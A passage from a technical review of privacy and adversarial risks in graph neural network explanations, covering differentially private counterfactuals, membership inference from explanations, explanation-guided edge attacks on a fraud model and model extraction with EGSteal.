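To measure the leak in practice, Yao and Zhao gave an attacker the exact probability of every suggestion with and without a given tie. No attack on a single suggestion can do better than one that uses these probabilities. Across 80 pairs of graphs per dataset, at ε = 8, the attacker's AUC averaged 0.50 and reached 0.59 on the worst pair.

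The average is low mainly because most ties made no difference. The probabilities were identical in 73 of the 80 pairs on Cora and 77 of the 80 on CiteSeer, so those pairs had no difference to detect. The worst result therefore comes from only ten informative pairs, whereas the test of noisy explanations used 1,500 pairs. A larger test could well find a pair that leaks more.

Long lists of candidates also help to hide ties. In the example with three candidates, the same attack would have an AUC of 0.85. Borderline papers in Cora have 877 candidates on average, and the probability is divided among so many that a typical suggestion reveals little. An unusual suggestion can still reveal a lot. One was 35 times as likely under one graph as under the other, enough to raise a 10% suspicion about a tie to 80%.

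The largest score change Yao and Zhao report in these tests is 0.96, which is the highest score their formula can give to any change. A real tie in the tests therefore had the largest possible effect, though Yao and Zhao take the result as a sign of a margin below the limit of 1.

### How often the suggestions work

The table shows how often a suggestion changed the model's prediction on the real graph. "No noise" means always choosing the best candidate on the list:

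| Papers explained | Links already public | Cora, ε = 0.5 | Cora, ε = 8 | Cora, no noise | CiteSeer, ε = 0.5 | CiteSeer, ε = 8 | CiteSeer, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 8% | 14% | 17% | 8% | 14% | 15% |
| Ordinary | 70% | 12% | 21% | 25% | 11% | 22% | 23% |
| Borderline | 50% | 30% | 48% | 50% | 17% | 35% | 37% |
| Borderline | 70% | 37% | 61% | 63% | 29% | 53% | 57% |

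The samples are small, with 48 ordinary and 30 borderline papers per dataset.

Yao and Zhao conclude that privacy reduces success less than any other part of the process, since the random choice at ε = 8 keeps 83% to 97% of the success that the restricted list allows. But the firm only needs that list because of the privacy guarantee. An explainer without privacy protection found a working change for every one of these ordinary papers in Cora, so privacy reduces their success rate from 100% to between 14% and 21%.

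About half of the remaining success comes from chance. At ε = 0.5, the firm is at most 1.27 times as likely to pick the best candidate as the worst, so it chooses almost at random. Its suggestions still work about half as often as they do at ε = 8.

The public snapshot is a demanding requirement. A social network with visible friend lists might have one, but a payment firm could hardly publish half of its shared-device records. If the snapshot did not include the tablet, PrivCFS could never suggest cutting the tie to Ben, the only single cut that clears Ana. The experiments used a random share of the current links as the snapshot, so every tie in it still existed. An older snapshot would contain ties that have since ended, making some suggestions useless.

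Results were better for borderline papers, but a firm that picked out borderline cases to explain would reveal something about those people's ties, because whether someone is borderline depends on their ties. The firm would have to use extra privacy budget for the selection.

Most of PrivCFS's suggestions for ordinary targets may not count as counterfactual explanations, because they don't change the prediction. The suggestions aren't small either, using between 3.1 and 3.9 of the five permitted changes on average. The features seem to be padding, since a list with only features contained no working suggestion in a test on borderline papers. PrivCFS also returned "no suggestion" in only 0.4% of cases or fewer, because that option competes with hundreds of others.

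The firm knows which suggestions fail, but withholding them would reveal something about the ties and break the guarantee. Ana cannot check the suggestions without seeing the graph, so she might cut off two people for nothing. PrivCFS is better described as a source of private hints, which may suit an analyst who can tolerate many failures but not a customer who has to act on a single hint.

### Randomising the graph did better on small datasets

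The method that Yao and Zhao reject gave working advice more often than PrivCFS did. These are the success rates in their full comparison:

| Papers explained | Randomised response on the graph, ε = 7.2 | PrivCFS, half the links public, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, ordinary | 98% | 14% |
| Cora, borderline | 63% | 48% |
| CiteSeer, ordinary | 88% | 14% |
| CiteSeer, borderline | 73% | 35% |

Randomised response also pays its budget once for all explanations, while PrivCFS pays again for each one.

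The comparison is not entirely fair, because the explainers that ran on the noisy graph could make larger changes than PrivCFS allows. When Yao and Zhao limited a graph-noise method to the PrivCFS list, it found no working suggestions for borderline papers. But they tried this only with Gaussian noise, not with randomised response.

A better argument for PrivCFS is that it suits large networks better than randomised response does. Under randomised response, the number of false links per account grows with the number of accounts. At ε = 7.2, it is about 2 in Cora but would be about 750 in a network of a million people, far more than the number of real links. PrivCFS only has to examine the target's neighbourhood. In a graph of 15,000 papers, 96% of its suggestions worked at ε = 8, although that test covered only ten papers, all ones on which the model was almost undecided.

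### Each new explanation costs more budget

Under basic accounting, ten PrivCFS explanations at ε = 8 bring the total ε to 80. To keep the total at 8 over 16 explanations, the firm would have to use ε = 0.5 for each, which makes the choice nearly random. It can store Ana's suggestion and repeat it without adding to the total, but generating a new one at ε = 8 adds another 8.

Explanations given to other people also add to a tie's privacy loss. In a two-layer model, a tie can affect the output for everyone within two steps of either end. That includes all five accounts in the ring, so explaining each of them once brings the privacy loss for the tie between Ana and Ben to 40. Borderline papers in Cora have about 33 papers in their two-step neighbourhoods on average, so explaining every paper near a tie could bring its privacy loss into the hundreds.

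Better mathematics helps only a little. *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) uses a special property of the exponential mechanism to get tighter bounds on total privacy loss. The improvement is large when each release has a small budget, but ten releases at ε = 8 would still have a total ε of more than 70 with δ at 0.00001. *Permute-and-Flip*, by McKenna and Sheldon, presents a different selection rule whose expected score is at least as high as the exponential mechanism's for the same budget, but it could not help Ana if nothing on the list works.

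### What ε = 8 permits, and what it leaves out

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) converts a budget into the largest possible change in an attacker's belief:

largest change = ( e^(ε/2) − 1 ) / ( e^(ε/2) + 1 )

At ε = 8, an attacker's estimate of the probability that a tie exists could rise by as much as 0.96, from 1.8% to 98.2%. At ε = 1, it could rise by at most 0.24, from 38% to 62%.

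Ted's blog post *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* makes a reasonable case for accepting large budgets anyway. It argues that organisations that reject them usually fall back on improvised methods with no guarantee, and that practical attacks tend to do poorly even when ε is large. If a better attack appears, the organisation can lower ε instead of redesigning the system. PrivCFS at ε = 8 is safer than the noisy explanations that revealed some ties completely, but lowering ε to 0.5 would roughly halve its already low success rate.

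The guarantee also covers only one tie at a time. The survey *Private Graph Data Release* (2021) contrasts this with node-level privacy, which protects a person's presence in the data and all their ties together. According to *N2E*, the budget for a group of ties is the budget for one tie multiplied by the number of ties in the group. One suggestion at ε = 8 therefore has a budget of 16 for Ana's two ties, and 160 for someone with 20.

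PrivCFS treats features as public and does not protect them. This is harmless on citation networks, where the features are words in published papers, but in fraud detection the features may be more sensitive than the ties.

The guarantee also does not cover what the trained model reveals about the ties it learned from. The firm could train the model with differential privacy, but it would still need PrivCFS. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) explain in *SoK* that an explanation computed only from a privately trained model does not weaken the guarantee for the training data. A graph counterfactual is not computed only from the model, because the explainer rereads the private ties to find which deletions change the prediction.

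### Private counterfactuals for data without ties

Yao and Zhao believe their guarantee is the first of its kind for a complete graph counterfactual. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) found that the methods it covered did not address privacy. It proposed either building privacy rules into the explainer or checking each explanation against them afterwards, but offered no mathematical guarantee.

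Methods for tables of individual records are more developed. In *Differentially Private Counterfactuals via Functional Mechanism*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2022) train a neural network with noise and use it to construct an average example of each class, then search near that example for a profile that changes the decision. They add the noise only once, so all queries share one privacy budget. With budgets of 0.025 and 0.75, 83% to 97% of their counterfactuals worked on three datasets about income, hospital patients and loans.

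Those results look far better than PrivCFS's, but the task is easier. An invented profile with a higher income can still be useful advice, but Ana needs to know which of her actual ties to cut, and an average customer has no ties to her contacts. The privacy budget also doesn't cover the model being explained, and neither does PrivCFS's.

The 2023 paper *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* adds noise to a person's predicted probability of approval, then uses the model's exact weights to calculate how far the person's features would have to move to change the decision. Those weights also come from the training data, so the stated guarantee holds only if they are already public or separately protected.

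Another method, presented in *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025), protects the person seeking an explanation. A rejected applicant can find the most similar accepted applicant without showing the institution their own data, because the method splits the query between servers that must not share what they receive. Yao and Zhao list an earlier version as differentially private, but it relies on splitting the query instead. The method gives the applicant perfect privacy, but the counterfactual they receive is another person's real record.

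## Inferring who was in the training data

The attacks described so far recover ties, but explanations can also help an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Researchers call this membership inference. The attacker usually already has the record and submits it to the model, so the only secret is whether the firm used it for training.

Revealing that someone was in the training data often hardly matters. If the payment firm trained its model on every customer, finding Elif in the data would show only that she is a customer. But suppose the firm trained it only on customers whom its investigators had reviewed. Although they cleared Elif and her record is labeled "honest", anyone who finds out that it was in the training data learns that she was under investigation, which neither her ties nor her features would show.

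Yıldırım and Khosla (2026), in *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks*, imagine a social network that trains a mental-health classifier on users it has privately flagged as vulnerable, partly because of posts they deleted. The users' friendships and ages may be public, but the flag is not. Absence from the training data can also reveal something sensitive. If a company trains a model on applicants it has shortlisted for leadership, an employee missing from the data was probably passed over.

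### Membership of a node, an edge or a whole graph

What counts as a record depends on what the model predicts, as Khosla (2026) explains in *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*. A record is a node for a model that classifies accounts, an edge for a friend recommender, and a whole graph for a model that predicts whether molecules are toxic.

Edge membership is close to link inference, but a tie can exist without being in the training data. For example, a developer might hold back the tie between Ana and Ben to test the recommender later. Reporting that tie would be correct for link inference but wrong for edge membership.

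Many experiments on Cora train the model on the full citation graph and hide only the labels of the test papers. Yıldırım and Khosla call node membership ill-defined in this setting because every paper in the graph is part of the training input. Both 2026 studies therefore examine models trained without the test nodes or their links.

### Why explanations of training records vary less

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found a simple rule for models that use ordinary tables of data. The attacker takes the feature explanation φ of a record x and computes how much its scores vary across the features:

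Var(φ(x)) = Σᵢ ( φᵢ(x) − μ )²

Here μ is the average score. If the result is at or below a threshold τ, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data.

The rule works because training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records. Far from the boundary, the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, and small changes to the record barely move it. The gradients are then all close to zero, so they differ little from one another.

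The invented firm's model cannot show this effect, because without the softmax its gradients are the same for every account. With two classes, the softmax multiplies each gradient by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of "honest". Suppose a model that ignores ties has a weight of −2 for disputed payments and 1 for account age:

| | Elif (in the training data) | Carla (not in the training data) |
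|---|---|---|
| Probability of "honest", p | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.24 |
| Grad score for disputed payments | −0.020 | −0.48 |
| Grad score for account age | 0.010 | 0.24 |
| Variance | 0.0004 | 0.26 |

A threshold of 0.01 would classify both women correctly. But the rule only detects confidence, and a customer who was not in the training data might also get 0.99 if her record is spotless.

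In a model this simple, the variance is always 4.5 times the square of p(1 − p), so the explanation reveals nothing new if the firm already publishes the probability, but it does if the firm gives customers only a decision and an explanation. Similarly, Shokri and colleagues found in their experiments that combining explanations with predictions or with the model's error worked no better than using the most informative of them alone.

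They ran 100 attacks on each of six datasets, always with equal numbers of members and non-members:

| Dataset | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack using gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 100% | 75% | Succeeds |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 98% | 52% | Succeeds |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 97% | 29% | Fails |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 93% | 53% | Fails |
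| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 64% | 61% | Fails |
| Adult (census records) | 85% | 85% | Fails |

The Hospital and Adult models do about as well on new records as on training records, so they hardly overfit and there is little to detect. The image models overfit badly, but their gradient variance differs so much from one image to the next that it hides the difference between training images and new ones.

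The relation between gradients and membership also depends on the number of features. In tests with artificial data, there was almost no relation with 100 features or fewer. One appeared at around 1,000 features and weakened when the model had too many features to learn from.

Other gradient-based explainers also leaked, though somewhat less than plain gradients. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, leaked the most of these. With SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, the attacker did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues attribute this to SmoothGrad's use of unrealistic inputs, which can also make an explanation less faithful.

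The most dangerous explanations in the study justify a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most. These explanations directly reveal who was in the training data, and the researchers recovered almost all of some datasets with many features by choosing queries carefully. Records from minorities were at particular risk because unusual records have more influence on the model.

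### Why a few confident identifications matter more than average accuracy

Suppose 1,000 of the firm's 100,000 customers are in the training data, and compare two attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members it accuses | 60% | 10% |
| Share of non-members it accuses | 40% | 0.1% |
| Average of the accuracy on members and on non-members | 60% | 55% |
| Members accused | 600 | 100 |
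| Non-members accused | 39,600 | 99 |
| Chance that an accusation is right | 1.5% | 50% |

Attack A looks better on average, but being flagged by it is nearly useless as evidence of membership. Attack B misses 90% of members, but half of the people it flags were under investigation. Researchers therefore increasingly report the share of members an attack finds when it wrongly flags only 1% or 0.1% of non-members.

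Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, designed attacks to do well on this measure. A single threshold for everyone confuses members with people whose records are easy to classify, so their method compares each record with itself. The attacker trains many imitation models, known as shadow models, on similar data. Some include Elif's record and some don't. For each group, the attacker computes the mean and standard deviation of the variance of her explanation, and then compares the variance v from the real model with both:

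Λ = N( v ; μ_in, σ_in² ) / N( v ; μ_out, σ_out² )

N is the height of a bell curve at v. Suppose the variance is typically 0.02 (standard deviation 0.01) with Elif in the data and 0.05 (standard deviation 0.02) without her. If the real model gives 0.02, Λ is about 6, so this result is about six times as likely if she was in the data. For a customer with a spotless record, the variance would be similar with or without them in the data, so Λ would be close to 1, which prevents the false alarm.

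A second version replaces the variance with the L1 norm, the sum of the scores' absolute values. The researchers tested both on image classifiers that they had adapted from existing models. The table shows the share of members found with Grad-Input explanations when the attack wrongly accuses 0.1% of non-members, with the AUC in brackets:

| Dataset | One threshold for everyone | Likelihood ratio, variance | Likelihood ratio, L1 norm |
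|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12% (0.56) | 2.5% (0.61) | 9.3% (0.64) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.21% (0.65) | 2.0% (0.67) | 2.2% (0.72) |
| Food 101 | 0.12% (0.51) | 0.7% (0.52) | 20.3% (0.78) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.12% (0.54) | 1.2% (0.59) | 1.5% (0.60) |

On CIFAR-10, the AUC rose only from 0.56 to 0.64, but the attack found nearly 80 times as many members. The Food 101 result is less certain, with a reported spread of plus or minus 14 percentage points.

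The L1 attack also beat a strong attack based on the model's error, which found 5.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and needed the true labels. Explanations may therefore contain more information about membership than Shokri and colleagues detected, but Huang and colleagues compared these two attacks on only one model and one explainer.

The researchers also tested adapting the models with differential privacy as a defence. At ε = 8, the L1 attack still had slight success on CIFAR-10, but in most other cases it did no better than guessing. The models stayed accurate, but the researchers did not check whether the explanations were still useful.

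### Distance and robustness as clues

The survey by Oksuz and colleagues, which covers work up to August 2026, distinguishes three ways explanations leak whether a record was in the training data. The first is statistics such as variance. The second is the record's distance to the decision boundary, which a counterfactual explanation can reveal. The third is robustness. The attacker uses the explanation to choose which parts of the record to disturb, then observes how quickly the model's confidence falls.

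An attack by Han Liu and colleagues disturbs images with the help of explanations and uses the model's robustness to infer which images were in the training data. On CIFAR-100 it had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93 and found 2.2% to 3.7% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. But a version that disturbed images without using explanations also did much better than older attacks. As Oksuz and colleagues argue, studies should compare an attack with the same attack minus the explanation, but many change several things at once.

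Hamdache, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, use distance. One version relies on LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the original model's answers for similar records. If that linear model has slopes e and gives a record the value f, the record's distance from the boundary is roughly

d = | f − 0.5 | / |e|

Suppose Elif and Carla both have slopes of −0.3 and 0.4, so |e| is 0.5. If Elif's value is 0.9 and Carla's is 0.6, their distances are 0.8 and 0.2. For a counterfactual, the attacker measures how far the suggested record is from the original.

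The attacker needs about 30 records whose membership they already know, perhaps from a leak or from having contributed data. They use these records to set the threshold and to find out whether members are nearer to the boundary than non-members or further from it, since this varies. After that, testing each person takes only one query.

The next table gives the share of correct guesses. The second column shows a much simpler attack, which guesses that every record the model classifies correctly was in the training data. The last three columns each correspond to a method for generating counterfactuals.

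| Dataset | No explanation | LIME | NICE | Wachter | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 69% | 85% | 85% | 92% | 95% |
| Location | 66% | 71% | 74% | 80% | 80% |
| Texas | 65% | 64% | 63% | 76% | 82% |

On Texas, attacks using LIME and NICE explanations did slightly worse than the simple guess. On Adult, the counterfactual attacks were right only about half the time. An older attack by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, which doesn't use explanations, achieved 87%, 89% and 80% accuracy on the three datasets in the table, but needed about 10,000 queries per record. Explanations therefore reduce the number of queries more reliably than they improve accuracy. That still matters, because a firm can block a user who sends 10,000 nearly identical queries but would hardly notice a single query.

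Even a failure to find a counterfactual can suggest that a record was in the training data. On the Texas dataset, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 96% of non-members but only 78% of members, presumably because members were often too far from the decision boundary.

The LIME results also show that it is risky to call an explainer safe after one attack fails. The distance calculated from LIME explanations reveals membership on Purchase, even though the variance of LIME's scores revealed nothing useful about Purchase or Texas. The success rates are averages, so they don't show how many members an attacker could identify with confidence.

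### Making explainers leak less

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, tried to fix the explainers themselves. They trained a neural network to recognise members of the training data from explanations alone and tested it against 15 explainers. They then hardened each explainer. If it had adjustable settings, they searched for a combination that leaked little. If it didn't, they limited extreme scores, set weak ones to zero and added noise.

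These are some of their results for a dataset of traffic signs, as the share of members found at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

| Explainer | Default | Hardened | Default, but model trained with differential privacy (ε = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (gradients without their signs) | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.5% | 15.9% | 0.4% |
| LIME | 21.5% | 0.1% | 18.5% |
| Anchors (features that suffice to fix the prediction) | 80.8% | 0.0% | 67.4% |

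The default figures probably overstate the danger. When Ben Hmida and colleagues first trained their attack in the usual way, it found only 0.07% to 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The figures rose after they gave it non-members from a different kind of data than the members, and they reported the best of 20 runs. If the non-members in the final test differed in the same way, the attack could have succeeded by distinguishing two kinds of image.

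The last column adds to this doubt. Private training at ε = 9 does not mathematically rule out a 67% success rate, but Huang and colleagues found that their attack had at most slight success against private training at ε = 8. An attack that still succeeds 67% of the time under private training may be detecting something other than membership.

The claim that hardening reduces an explanation's usefulness by at most 3.3% on average is also weak. Ben Hmida and colleagues measure usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. By that measure, an explainer that gave everyone the same answer would score perfectly. They also choose the settings that work best against their own attack, so a different attack might still succeed. They acknowledge that hardening offers no formal guarantee.

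### How ties affect membership

GNNs leak which nodes were in their training data even without explanations. Khosla tested three types of GNN on Cora, PubMed and a network of Wikipedia pages called Chameleon. The attacker saw each node's predicted probabilities and the model's error, and already knew whether each of 10% to 80% of the nodes was in the training data. Khosla measured success as the share of training nodes (members) classified as members minus the share of non-members classified as members.

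Overfitting, the usual explanation for such leaks, does not fully explain them in a GNN, because a trained GNN can give the same person different scores depending on which ties are included in the query. Suppose the firm trained its model on only Ana, Ben and Dev. When the query includes only the ties among them, the graph convolutional network formula gives Ana a score of 6.6. When it includes the whole ring, Carla's record also affects the score, which falls to 5, closer to the threshold of 4. The extra ties make Ana look less like a training record, although the model is the same.

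Khosla found this effect in most tests on Cora and Chameleon. Adding the ties between training and test nodes sharply reduced the attack's success for two of the three GNN types. When Khosla removed all ties from the queries, the gap between training and test accuracy often stayed the same or grew, yet the attack did worse. A firm that looked only at that gap could misjudge the risk.

The way a firm selects its training data also affects leakage. Snowball sampling starts with a few people, adds some of their contacts, then some of those people's contacts, and so on. Fraud investigations can grow this way, since an investigator who suspects Ben will probably look next at whoever shares his devices. Khosla generally found more leakage with snowball sampling than with random sampling. Yıldırım and Khosla found the same on Cora, but slightly less leakage with snowball sampling on CiteSeer.

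### Why linked records are not independent

Tests of membership inference normally assume that members and non-members are exchangeable, meaning that nothing in the data itself would reveal if one were swapped for the other. Any successful guess must then rely on information from the model.

Khosla proves that ties can break this assumption. If the training data contains Ana, Ben and Dev, Ana's only neighbour in the training graph is Ben. If the data contained Carla instead of Ben, Ana's only neighbour would be Carla. An attacker who knows Ana's neighbours in the training graph therefore knows whether Ben or Carla was in the data without querying the model.

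Linked records undermine a common way to check differential privacy. An attack that succeeds more often than the developer's claimed ε allows proves that the model's true ε is higher, but only if the records are independent. When records are linked, the attack may have succeeded because of how the developer chose its data, which noise added during training doesn't hide.

Yıldırım and Khosla propose a measure that includes this prior knowledge:

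P(member | output) / P(non-member | output) = P(member) / P(non-member) × P(output | member) / P(output | non-member)

The last ratio is the strength of the model's evidence, such as the 6 in Elif's example. As with inferred ties, the same evidence can make membership nearly certain for someone who was already likely to be a member, such as a person who shares a phone with a known suspect.

Their definition limits these final odds to at most e^ε for every node. The limit can never be lower than the highest odds before the attack, even if the model outputs pure noise. As with differential privacy, the limit also covers explanations computed only from the protected output. In one experiment on Cora, they estimated ε using 1,000 shadow models and an attack that ignored prior knowledge. The estimate was 2.3 for random sampling (odds of about 10 to 1) and 4.8 for snowball sampling (about 120 to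 1). With an attack that used prior knowledge, the estimates were 5.4 and 6.1.

### Whether the explanation attacks would work on GNNs

The survey by Oksuz and colleagues covers nine studies of membership inference from explanations, which use tables, images and sensor data. The later XposedMIA uses tables and images. None of this work uses graph data, so the conclusion that explanations of a GNN would reveal who was in its training data is an extrapolation.

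There are good reasons to expect some leakage. GNNs can overfit, and their predictions already leak membership. If the firm explains a predicted probability, the softmax flattens the gradients of confident predictions, as it does in other models. Cora's 1,433 features are also in the range where Shokri and colleagues found that gradients were related to membership.

But a node's gradient also includes terms from its neighbours, so a member's explanation may partly reflect non-members, and it changes with the ties in the query. If the firm explains the raw score instead of the probability, the softmax no longer flattens the gradient. Distance may also be a poor clue to membership when counterfactuals delete ties. Lucic and colleagues' counterfactuals removed only about two ties on average, so many members and non-members would have the same distance.

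The extrapolation is weakest for fraud detection with few features. The attacks on tables failed on Adult, which, like the Bitcoin and Credit datasets, has few features. To test this directly, researchers could train a GNN on part of a payment network and run the same attack with and without explanations, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. They would also have to vary how they choose the training accounts, since an investigation that follows ties can expose Ana through Ben before anyone queries the model.

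## Using explanations to choose which links to forge

Explanations can also help people change a model's output. Ana could use her explanation to get an unfair flag removed, but Dev, who is a fraudster, could use his to escape detection.

### What counts as an attack on a graph

An attack on a graph is a change of at most a set number of edges that alters a model's output. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *ATEX-CF*, write the attacker's problem roughly as follows:

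maximise error( f(A′, X, v), y ) subject to |A′ − A| ≤ κ

A is the table of links, A′ is the altered table, and f(A′, X, v) is the model's output for node v, whose correct label is y. The edge budget κ limits |A′ − A|, the number of edges added or deleted. Attackers keep κ small so that nobody notices the changes. In the ring, cutting the tie between Ben and Dev would lower Dev's score from 5.3 to 1.7, so a budget of one is enough to clear him.

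In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the firm has trained the model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data and therefore the resulting model. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training examples and usually gives them false labels. The model then works normally except when the trigger is present, when it gives the output the attacker chose.

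Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs, and a gray-box attacker has an intermediate level of access.

Chanda, Gheshlaghi and Soltani (2023), in *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation*, trace this research back to Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues published in 2018. Nettack uses a substitute model to select changes by their effect on the model's confidence, but it is too slow for very large graphs. Later attacks used reinforcement learning, which can work from the model's outputs alone, or gradients, which rate many edges at once. GOttack (2025), a recent attack, selects nodes to link to by their position in the surrounding network.

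### Why an explanation doesn't show which link to add

Attacks mostly add edges, but most explainers score only edges that already exist. An average paper in Cora has about four links, which an edge explanation can rank. The explanation doesn't cover the roughly 2,700 papers that the paper isn't linked to, and an attacker who wants to add five links can choose from them in more than a thousand trillion ways.

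An attacker also cannot simply pick accounts that look harmless. Suppose Ana wants to lower her score of 5 by forging one link. Neither Elif nor a new account with no contacts has any disputed payments. A tie to Elif would lower Ana's score only to 4.3, so the model would still flag her, but a tie to the new account would lower it to 3.8 and clear her. Elif helps less because Dev's and Carla's disputes reach Ana through Elif. Ana's explanation gives Elif a score of zero and leaves out the new account, so Ana cannot learn of this difference from it.

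A white-box attacker doesn't have this problem. A gradient attack calculates how changing each entry in the table of links would affect the model's error, including the zeros that stand for missing links. Someone who has explanations but not the model has to work around the problem. They could remove a link that the explanation marks as damaging, imitate neighbours that count in their favour, or train a copy of the model and use it to plan the attack.

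### Removing a damaging tie

Removing a tie is the simplest approach, because a counterfactual explanation already identifies which tie to cut, so the recipient doesn't need a model or any calculation.

Zhang and colleagues compared explainers with attacks, allowing each at most five edge changes. The explainers in this table could only delete edges, while the attacks and their own method, ATEX-CF, could also add them. PGExplainer trains a neural network to predict which edges matter. Loan-Decision is an artificial social network of 1,000 loan applicants.

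| Method | Cora: predictions changed | Cora: edges used | Loan-Decision: predictions changed | Loan-Decision: edges used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 14% | 2.4 | 10% | 2.8 |
| GNNExplainer | 22% | 2.6 | 16% | 2.6 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 49% | 1.7 | 45% | 1.4 |
| Nettack | 53% | 5 | 34% | 5 |
| GOttack | 53% | 5 | 35% | 5 |
| ATEX-CF | 72% | 1.6 | 68% | 1.3 |

CF-GNNExplainer searches for the fewest edge deletions that change a prediction. On Cora it was nearly as effective as the attacks, and on Loan-Decision it was more effective. On a much larger citation network, it changed only 45% of predictions, while Nettack changed 86%. Deleting the edges that GNNExplainer ranked highest was much less effective, so an explanation of what supports a prediction is a poor guide to which deletions would change it.

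The Loan-Decision result is less useful to an applicant than it looks. In the dataset, people are approved if they have an income above 5 and more than three ties. Under that rule, deleting ties can turn an approval into a rejection but never the reverse. If the model learned the rule, CF-GNNExplainer's successes were changes that no applicant would want. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose income is high enough but who has only three ties, so she would be approved if she added one.

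On Cora, ATEX-CF changed 70% of predictions when adding edges carried the same penalty as deleting them, and 42% when the penalty was too high for it to add any. In a payment network, an attacker would probably find deleting edges harder than adding them, because anyone can send a payment but nobody outside the firm can erase one from its records. A counterfactual that only deletes edges may therefore describe a change that its recipient can't make. Ana can stop using the tablet, for example, but the firm may keep the old logins.

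### Imitating helpful neighbours

Someone who wants to add a tie could look for accounts that resemble a neighbour who already helps them. For Ana, that neighbour would be Carla, whose tie dilutes Ben's influence.

Many explanations wouldn't show Ana this. Grad-Input makes Carla look harmful because it counts her disputes but doesn't measure the dilution. Ana would need a counterfactual or the model itself to discover that Carla helps.

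Imitation also works less well than choosing freely. Suppose Ana forges a tie to an account like Carla's, with three disputed payments and one contact who has none. Her score falls to 4.3, and she needs a second such tie to bring it just below 4, whereas one tie to the new account with no disputes was enough to clear her.

The published evidence for this approach is indirect. GOttack relies on the idea that nodes with similar positions in their surroundings have similar effects on a target, and Zhang and colleagues report experiments that support this idea. But GOttack finds useful positions by studying attacks on a model, not by reading explanations.

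### Copying the model with EGSteal

Model extraction means training a copy of a model from its answers to queries. An attacker can test any number of forged links on the copy without the firm noticing. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents EGSteal, which uses explanations to make a better copy from a limited number of queries.

The attacker submits a graph and receives the model's prediction with an importance score for every node. EGSteal trains the copy to reproduce both. The copy computes its own importance scores with a method called Graph-CAM:

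E′(v) = Σₖ w(k) · F(k,v)

F(k,v) is the k-th number that the copy's last layer computes for node v, and w(k) is the weight of that number for the predicted class. Graph-CAM needs no separate training, and the attacker can adjust the copy directly to improve these scores.

Scores from different explainers can have very different scales, so EGSteal compares only their order. For every pair of nodes i and j, it calculates

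Δ = E′(i) − E′(j)

loss = −r · log σ(Δ) − (1 − r) · log( 1 − σ(Δ) )

where r is 1 if the target model's explanation ranks i above j and 0 if not, and σ converts Δ to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the target ranks Ben above Carla. If the copy scores Ben 0.5 higher than Carla, the loss is 0.47. If it scores him 0.5 lower, the loss is 0.97, and if it scores him 3 higher, the loss is only 0.05. EGSteal averages this over all pairs, multiplies it by a weight λ, and adds it to the ordinary error in the copy's predictions.

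EGSteal can also create several training examples from one of the target's answers, without making more queries. It randomly removes some of the nodes with the lowest importance scores or changes their edges, on the assumption that the target's prediction would stay the same. The remaining nodes keep their importance scores.

Ma and colleagues tested EGSteal on seven datasets of molecules, in which the nodes are atoms and the model classifies the whole molecule. For most tests, the number of queries was equal to 12% of the dataset. These are the results for the NCI1 dataset:

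| Attack | Uses explanations | Same prediction as the target | Rank correlation of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic copy from predictions | No | 76.2% | 0.15 |
| GNNStealing | No | 80.4% | 0.19 |
| MRME (matches gradients) | Yes | 76.6% | 0.15 |
| EGSteal | Yes | 87.8% | 0.42 |

A rank correlation of 0 means the two explanations order the nodes independently, and 1 means they order them identically. If no two nodes share a rank, EGSteal's 0.42 means the copy puts about 71% of pairs of nodes in the same order as the target, compared with 59% for GNNStealing.

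EGSteal's improvement in these tests came mostly from having an explainer similar to the target's, even though the attacker supposedly doesn't know which explainer the firm uses. When the target also used Graph-CAM, or the closely related Grad-CAM, EGSteal's copy agreed with it on 87% to 88% of NCI1 molecules. With Grad, GNNExplainer or PGExplainer, the figure was about 78%, only two points better than the basic copy and worse than GNNStealing, which received the target's full class scores as well as its predictions.

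The results also depend on the target model. When Ma and colleagues attacked a graph convolutional network on NCI1, EGSteal and MRME both reached 85.9% agreement, and the basic copy reached 85.4%. EGSteal's copy still ranked the atoms much more like the target did, but its predictions were hardly better than the basic copy's.

On a dataset of HIV drug candidates, GNNStealing had the higher agreement, 97.6% against 95.5%. Its result was the same in all five runs, which suggests that its copy gave every molecule the same answer. A copy that does this scores well when one class is rare, as fraud usually is, so high agreement on fraud data would not prove that a copy is useful.

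### What would have to hold on a social network

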